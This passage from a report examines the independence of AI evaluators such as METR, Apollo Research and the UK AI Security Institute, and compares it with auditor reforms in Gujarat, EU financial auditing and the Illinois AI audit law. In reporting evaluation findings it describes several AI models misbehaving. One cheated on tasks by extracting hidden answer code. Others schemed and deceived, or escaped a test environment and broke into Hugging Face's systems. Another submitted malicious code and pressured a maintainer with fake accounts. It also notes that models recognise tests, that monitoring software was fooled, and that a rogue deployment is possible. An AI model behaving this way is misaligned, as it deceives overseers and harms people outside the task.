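Terms that restrict criticism are weaker evidence of industry control than they seem, because many researchers work under them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by 23 researchers, academics and artists, argues that the terms of service for popular models often prohibit research on their weaknesses. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies concerned. If everyone who tests a closed model has to accept such terms,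 accepting them does not distinguish a controlled team from an independent one.

A clause negotiated with one research body may let a company end that body's access to computing power or models because of what the body publishes. If the body cannot do its work without that access, the clause works much like a veto over publication and gives the company structural control. An ordinary right to cancel is weaker evidence of such control, because companies also cancel services over cost or security.

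### Access withdrawn from academic researchers

In 2023 Twitter cut off data access that academics had relied on to study subjects from weather disasters to misinformation. The cutoff came as the new owner, Elon Musk, was trying to make money from the service, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). It affected the company's admirers and critics alike, so it is poor evidence of retaliation, but it shows how quickly a whole field can lose its main source of data.

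In August 2021, Facebook took more targeted action against a team at New York University. It disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from its official library of advertisements. The researchers had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook said the extension broke its rules and put users' privacy at risk. The researchers said Facebook was silencing them because their work drew attention to problems on the platform. Facebook had objected to the extension since October 2020, so the findings may not have been the reason, but the action still stopped one group of critics while other researchers kept their access.

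The two cases suggest checking, when a company withdraws access, whether others doing similar work lost it too, whether the company had complained before the critical findings appeared, and whether it applied the same rule to friendlier researchers. With AI models, an automated filter may also mistake a security researcher's tests for an attack and suspend the account before any employee has looked at it. A quick reversal would point to such a mistake.

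Researchers may feel constrained even if no company is known to have withdrawn access. Adan and colleagues discuss Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. If they give in, the company never has to withdraw it. Companies could help test this by publishing how many applications for credits they receive and refuse, and how often they renew support for researchers who have criticised them. A much lower renewal rate for critics than for other researchers would be a warning sign, though critics might also be less likely to reapply.

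### Ways to reduce a supplier's power

Under the safe-harbour proposal, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith (legal protection) or suspend their accounts for it (technical protection). This would help most with standard terms of service, since it removes both threats without each team having to negotiate. But if the company decides what counts as good faith, it can still exclude a critic by calling the work abusive. A safe harbour also does not oblige a company to offer free credits or keep an old model running.

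Having several suppliers helps only if each can replace the others. Suppose a team has five, and each independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If any one of them would be enough, the chance that the team has to stop is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the team needs all five, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. A team can replace computing time fairly easily, but not access to closed models, because a benchmark that compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's models needs both companies.

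The strongest protection is to run downloadable models on public or university computers, where no company can cut off access to the model or the computing power. Singapore's institute used two such models, from Mistral and Google, in a multilingual test in 2025. This approach works badly for studying the most advanced closed models, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

Public computing also makes researchers depend on the government. NAIRR's 2024 call for proposals listed "societally-relevant research on AI safety" and work on climate among its focus areas. By September 2025, the list instead referred more broadly to AI "interpretability, security and trust" and no longer included climate. Researchers could still propose other subjects, but the focus areas took priority. A team that turned down company credits to protect its independence would still have to check whether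 its research fit the government's priorities.

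## METR, Apollo Research and the testing of unreleased models

Researchers can pay to use a released model, but anyone outside the developer needs an invitation to use an unreleased one. A few third-party evaluators are invited to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or doing AI research without human help. One, METR, is a nonprofit that accepts no money from AI companies. Another, Apollo Research, became a for-profit company in January 2026 and charges the developers it works for. OpenAI had the right to approve at least three of METR's reports before publication, although METR looks more independent than Apollo on funding alone.

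### From the invitation to the system card

Developers usually pick their own evaluators and have few to choose from. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, and also list the US and UK government institutes.

The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement and usually tests the model through an API, an interface for sending it requests from outside. The evaluator sees the model's answers but not the developer's own systems. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time, and some of the most serious risks arise during that use.

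OpenAI gave METR rather more for a test of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026: the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw text of the model's reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR then gave the model software tasks, having estimated how long each would take a skilled person. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against these estimated times, and the time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon".

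Sol cheated on these tasks more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
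| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Evaluators often have to rely on developers' unverified statements. For its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained assurances that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities, had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. Even a fully independent evaluator in that position would probably miss a well-prepared lie.

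After an outside evaluator tests a model, the developer usually describes the test in its system card, next to its own results, and the evaluator may publish a longer account. The developer writes the card, so it decides how much space the outside test gets.

### Who ran the tests in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, just over two per card, and the same few evaluators appear in different developers' cards. Some of them received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

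The 68% figure is not very worrying in itself, because a developer has to test a model repeatedly while building it, and outsiders could hardly do all of that work. Counting evaluations also gives a three-week investigation the same weight as a single set of questions.

Outside evaluators' funding is a better reason for concern. It comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is significantly more concentrated than expected by chance. If one large donor lost interest, or had a stake in a developer, several evaluators could be affected at once. However, the map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and shared funding does not show that anyone changed a result.

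### A nonprofit and a company

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for a lot of ordinary model use, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

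Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving the charity that had housed it as its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build products that make AI agents safer. One of these, Watcher, monitors coding agents for start-ups and multinational companies, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk*.

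Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid a fair market price, as in more established industries. Apollo will not accept fees that depend on the result. These rules cover some of the same subjects as the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025. Dave and colleagues note that the Forum's conditions address contingent pay and recusal.

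| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation |
| Sources of money | Donations and a small public contract | Fees, investors and some philanthropy |
| Payment from companies it tests | None, but free use of models | Generally the market price |
| Other money it refuses | Donations from employees of leading AI companies | Grants and investments from companies it tests |
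| Conflicts of interest among staff | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest | Keeps anyone with a financial interest off the evaluation |

Apollo's products create another conflict of interest, which its rules on fees do not cover. An alarming finding about AI agents might help Apollo sell its monitoring tools, but might also annoy a developer whose agents those tools have to work with. These incentives point in opposite directions, so it is hard to guess which way they would bias Apollo's results, if at all.

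Apollo has also reserved a board seat for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats in January 2026, so the other two directors could outvote him unless his seat carries additional powers.

### Shared staff and joint papers

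METR needs people who understand the newest models, and most jobs for such people are at the companies it evaluates. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, came from OpenAI and has said that she later sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce conflicts of interest. In a fundraising post, she wrote that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff and that their rising pay limits its hiring. An evaluator's employees may therefore be assessing a future employer, and researchers can't detect this by counting the employees' past jobs.

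Apollo's staff also write papers with the companies' researchers. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. On 3 December researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why such traits spread in training.

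Under the rule that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used for social media research, every Apollo author of these papers would now have a tie to OpenAI. But the July paper is unflattering to the industry, since it suggests that a standard training method can teach models to please whoever grades their work. The team also needed unreleased versions of o3, which only OpenAI could provide. Joint authorship here shows that Apollo depends on the companies for some of its research, but it is weak evidence of who decided the papers' conclusions.

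### What a company can remove

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both begin with a "note on independence". METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post" because the company had shared sensitive information.

METR had published a similar note with its GPT-5 report in August 2025. Sato, a METR researcher, later listed what METR had redacted:

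- details and wording from the checklist of OpenAI's assurances
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI six days before publication

Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

METR went further in its note on Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, not approving conclusions about safety, and it did not change its conclusions. It could also publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

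Even unused, that right gave OpenAI structural control over part of what METR could publish about Sol, although OpenAI paid METR nothing.

METR had got better terms for a larger project earlier in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

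None of the four companies could veto the final report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. However, any company could have left the project silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

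In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

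| METR's work | Power to block publication | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | OpenAI reviewed the whole post |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | None over the final report | Companies could leave silently or remove their non-public information |
| Team inside Anthropic | None reported | Anthropic can require some redactions |

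The importance of the power to redact depends on who decides what counts as sensitive. A company with a broad right to redact could call almost any embarrassing detail commercially sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a narrow right, with the evaluator free to report whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

METR also limits what its staff may say. Under its confidentiality policy, employees may comment on an AI developer only if public information supports the comment (METR, 2026). They should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer is close to some capability, except in official communications. The policy is meant to prevent accidental leaks and applies to praise as much as criticism. Even so, it leaves the outsiders who know most about these companies with less freedom than others to discuss them.

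### Donors with stakes in AI companies

METR used to allow donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than 50% of its funding, according to a fundraising post by elizabethbarnes. That limit is far above the 10% or 15% that other professions treat as worrying. METR now refuses all donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies.

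The present rule covers employees but not outside shareholders. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it said that Jaan Tallinn had led the round and named Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. All three are connected to money for evaluators:

- Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations.
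- Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which is one of METR's donors. As a former chairman of Google, he also has a link to another company METR assesses.
- Moskovitz is a main funder of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo for general support.

The 2021 announcement does not show what any of these investors owns today, and there is no sign that they asked METR or Apollo to treat Anthropic leniently. Tallinn and Moskovitz have spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, so they may well want evaluators to find problems. These ties justify only asking how much of an evaluator's income comes from Anthropic shareholders.

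Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) makes the question more important. The first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Employees and early investors will be able to sell their shares much more easily, and some of the proceeds will probably go to AI safety organisations. METR's ban, as worded, would not stop a gift from somebody who had left Anthropic the week before. Pooled funds that support METR, such as Longview Philanthropy's, also make the original source of the money harder to identify.

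The listing could help in one respect. Donors whose wealth was tied up in Anthropic can now sell their shares and buy something else, and a damaging report on Claude would then cost them little. If they keep the shares, they could see within minutes how much such a report had cost them.

Outsiders may not learn which donors have sold. US rules generally require an investor to declare a stake above 5% of a listed company, but 5% of Anthropic at that valuation would be worth nearly $90 billion. Large foundations may have to report smaller holdings, but most individual donors will not have to.

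The listing also means that METR's staff inside Anthropic have information that could move the share price. METR already warns employees in its confidentiality policy that forecasts on public prediction markets can reveal secrets, and trading in Anthropic's shares is a more obvious danger.

### Whether evaluators serve as publicity

Critics who worry about extinction from AI argue that evaluators have become the companies' subordinates. They say an evaluator depends on the developer for access, so it avoids offending the developer, which can then tell the public that independent experts tested its model. The critics also think the arrangement puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company can continue until somebody shows that its model is dangerous.

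*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the field's independence and its science. People in the same social circle can share blind spots even if no company controls them, so this criticism is better evidence of possible bias than of structural control.

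METR concedes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the *Frontier Risk Report*, including the option to leave silently. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

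Companies' option to withdraw silently matters more than a few softened sentences, because readers cannot detect it. Suppose that 10 of 50 evaluations would produce adverse findings, and that companies stop half of those 10. Only 5 of the 45 published reports, or 11%, would then be adverse, even if every published word were honest. Evaluators could prevent this by announcing each project when it starts, so that readers would notice a missing report. METR's secrecy rules work against such announcements, because it gives each unreleased model an animal codename and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer supplied it.

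METR's main defence is that somebody has to work out how to do these assessments before anyone can require them, and that companies would be slower to take part if every trial brought formal oversight. This argument has some merit. Within a year, METR moved from reports that OpenAI had to approve to an industry-wide report that no company could veto, although it accepted the older terms again for Sol in June 2026.

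Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which also assesses AI companies, describes a dilemma that even an evaluator with no wish to please anyone faces. If the evaluator fills gaps in its information with a best guess, companies benefit from withholding damaging information. If it assumes the worst, its ratings may be wrong, and people with inside knowledge will dismiss them. For example, the AI Lab Watch project marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result.

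Shlegeris adds that losing official relationships with developers would inconvenience Redwood but not threaten its existence. An evaluator with other useful work can be blunter. METR is in a weaker position, having produced 12 of the 15 evaluation reports listed in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It wrote the other three, all about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement.

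Evaluators also have reasons to advertise their access. METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the GPT-5 evaluation was "a big step forward", and Barnes said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that wider access had made a more meaningful evaluation possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the *Frontier Risk Report* the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. These claims may be true, but a nonprofit that uses its access to raise money has a financial reason to keep that access, as well as a research one.

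### What they published about their hosts

METR has published findings unfavourable to the companies that give it access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. A survey that Anthropic relied on had too few responses and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

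METR did agree with the conclusion, based on other evidence, so the criticism embarrassed Anthropic somewhat but did not reduce its sales. Anthropic then prepared changes to its report. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews and advised readers to use the first. METR (2026) had done much the same in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Publishing both reviews is good evidence of independence because it lets readers see what METR thought before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

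Evaluators working inside the companies have also found faults. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026 attacking the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

The report on Sol is harder to judge. METR told the public that the model had cheated at a record rate, in a post that OpenAI could have stopped. It then called the discovery of this behaviour a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse. That inference is a bit generous, because the failures a company detects are weak evidence of how many it misses. METR added that it would worry if future models misbehaved less openly, since they might have learned to hide it. It also says that OpenAI's review did not change the post's tone, and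 there is no evidence against that.

Anthropic itself published Apollo's best-known adverse finding. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reported that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because of how often the model schemed and deceived. Anthropic released a later version and said it had fixed the underlying problem. The case shows that Apollo was willing to give a developer unwelcome advice and that Anthropic was willing to publish it. Apollo has published its general rules but not its contracts with developers, so it is unclear whether Apollo could have published the advice if Anthropic had objected.

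Companies have restricted access more often than they are known to have blocked a report. In the summer of 2026 METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

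That September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

Publication delays are so far a poor indicator of industry control. METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* about nine weeks after its assessment period ended, and its review of Anthropic's February report about three months after the month in that report's title. Ordinary work could explain either gap. METR has not reported a company holding up publication, though the silent exits and confidentiality agreements make this difficult to rule out.

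### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests unreleased models. In October 2026, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that went wrong in July. The model had internet access, and safeguards against hacking were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

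When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often identified the scenario as a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

This was at least as damaging to Anthropic as anything METR had published, and it also embarrassed the institute, whose own test had let the model reach a stranger. But it is only weak evidence that public money makes an evaluator bolder, because the institute needed little courage to report a failure that Anthropic was ready to discuss in public. In its own assessment, published the same month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

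State funding removes the problem of donors who own shares in AI companies, but a state-funded evaluator still needs those companies to give it access to their models. The institute had a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off because Anthropic had agreed to supply it. The institute also helps fund METR, so state-funded and donor-funded evaluators are not entirely separate.

The clearest difference is in the consequences for a developer that refuses access. Anthropic would face criticism if it stopped inviting METR, but it could turn to another evaluator. Shutting out the British government's institute would offend a state that can write laws about its products. That threat probably gives the institute more freedom to publish bad news than a nonprofit has, though a government that wanted to keep an AI company happy for other reasons could use the same influence to quieten its own testers.

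## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments can rarely inspect everything they regulate, so they often require companies to hire outside auditors, whom the companies usually choose and pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. Their two-year experiment covered pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they could check the auditors' readings against independent measurements. No comparable experiment exists for AI evaluators, but Illinois will soon require AI audits, and its law leaves developers to choose and pay their auditors.

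### Audits that the plants bought

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering third-party audits of polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each year a plant hired a private audit firm. The firm visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

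The system had formal safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

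### What the experiment changed

The experiment included all 473 plants eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues left a random half of them in the old system. For the other half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
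- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not compete for these audits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

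Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the accuracy of audits under the two systems.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their boilers. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where only 19% of the repeat measurements fell. A reading just under the limit probably attracted less attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

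The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still misreported results, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. A background check on one of these firms would have given the same result under either system, even though its reports were much more reliable under the new one.

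Plants in the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Capping the highest 1% of readings, which limits the effect of extreme values, roughly halves the estimate. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

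The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly above the limit. An accurate AI audit would likewise change little if nobody acted on bad results.

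### Which change made the difference

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any single part, including paying auditors from a central pool. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests the bonus may have contributed. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because all the plants in the new system got the bonus at the same time and something else might have changed then too.

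Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. Their argument is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

Repeat measurements also deter cheating more in a large market. If an auditor falsifies one reading at each of five plants, and each reading has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that a checker repeats at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For an AI auditor with two clients and one false conclusion about each, that chance would be only 36%. A regulator would have to repeat much more of the work to deter that auditor equally.

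Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court did not agree until 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie reported that, as of 2019, the repeat measurements had not started and officials were only scrutinising the reports. The 80% figure may therefore not hold for the statewide system.

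The experiment's pool came from funds raised for the study, while the plants pay for the statewide audits. If the statewide audits proved accurate, that would suggest that industry money does little harm when a company can neither choose its auditor nor vary the fee. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports results that would settle this.

### Fee limits, rotation and cooling-off in financial auditing

Financial regulators generally let companies hire and pay their own auditors, but limit how much an auditor depends on any one company. EU Regulation 537/2014 covers the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the firm can continue the audit for up to two more years.

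The international code of ethics for accountants also uses a 15% threshold. After two years above it, an outside accountant must review the audit before the firm issues its opinion, and after five years the firm must normally give up the client. Under both sets of rules, a firm that crosses 15% first faces extra checks and only later loses the client.

EU rotation rules generally require these companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer, and the partners in charge of the audit must change after seven. Under cooling-off rules, an audit partner must wait two years before taking a senior post at one of these clients, so that the prospect of the job is less likely to make the audit lenient.

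Regulators appear to have chosen the 15% figure by judgement rather than by measuring the point at which auditors become less honest. There is better evidence that dependence matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This supports limiting an auditor's dependence on a client, but does not show what the limit should be.

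The Gujarat results suggest that limiting each client's share of an auditor's income can leave the incentive for leniency in place when all the clients want lenient audits. A team that audited its maximum of 15 plants for equal fees would get about 7% of its income from each, less than half the EU threshold. Yet almost three in ten readings in the old system were false. The auditors had little reason to fear losing any one plant, but a reputation for leniency could win them work from all the plants.

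Rotation reduces what an auditor can lose by angering a client. In an invented example, an auditor has a 90% chance of reappointment each year, but a critical report lowers the next chance to 50%. Without rotation, the auditor can expect nine more years of work after a favourable report and five after a critical one, so the critical report costs the auditor four years' fees. With a three-year limit, a critical report in the first year costs only about three-quarters of a year's fees. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, a critical report does not affect the auditor's expected fees.

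Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, perhaps because a lenient auditor could always move on to another plant. Rotation also means that each new auditor has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of effort, as it does with a company's accounts. An AI evaluator working inside a developer would also need a lot of effort to learn how the developer works.

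Fee limits are especially hard to apply in AI because there are few leading developers. An auditor that worked only for these developers would need at least seven of them as clients, paying similar fees, to get no more than 15% of its income from each.

### The Illinois audit law

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. The audits apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

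California and New York have laws similar to Illinois's but do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules only if its audits are at least as strict.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to hire a third party for an "independent audit". The developer may pay the auditor. The act's two main conditions for independence are that neither side has "a financial interest in the other party" and that no payment depends on the audit's results.

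The Act does not define "financial interest". The term must exclude the audit fee, because the Act's next sentence permits it. Shares in the developer presumably count, and the Act sets no minimum holding. It is less clear whether the term covers a separate consulting contract, free use of the developer's models, or a donor to the auditor who owns shares in the developer. The audit report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but the Act does not require anyone with a conflict to step aside.

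The Act sets no fee limit and does not require auditor rotation or a cooling-off period. The developer can choose a different auditor every year, and the ban on payment by results does not stop it from replacing a critical one. In the invented example, no fee depends on a result, but the auditor still misses out on four years of work after writing a critical report.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat experiment | EU financial audits | Illinois AI audits |
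|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company's shareholders | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company | The developer |
| Can pay depend on a favourable result | Yes, in practice | No | No | No |
| Limit on dependence | 15 plants per team | Assignment outside the plant's control | Checks above 15% of fees | No limit |
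| Rotation | After three years | New assignments each year | Usually after ten years | None required |
| Checks on the auditor's work | Little oversight | 20% of readings repeated | Inspections by public authorities | None required |

The Illinois rules resemble Gujarat's old system more than its reformed one, but they have some advantages. The developer must publish each report, though with redactions, and the lead auditor must sign it. A well-known AI evaluator also has more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, but add that recent American history shows these incentives are not enough without oversight.

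The Act also gives auditors a legal right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. METR's work has depended on developers' willingness to share information, so a legal right to it would be an improvement. The maximum fine for skipping the audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The first-time maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit requirement.

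The audit checks compliance with only one section of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The developer can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, but the Act guarantees even the state only a redacted copy. Officials may therefore find it hard to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

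### The EU's code and the evaluators' own conditions

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires developers that sign it to have the model itself tested, while the Illinois audit looks at the developer's compliance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the code's requirement that these developers "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

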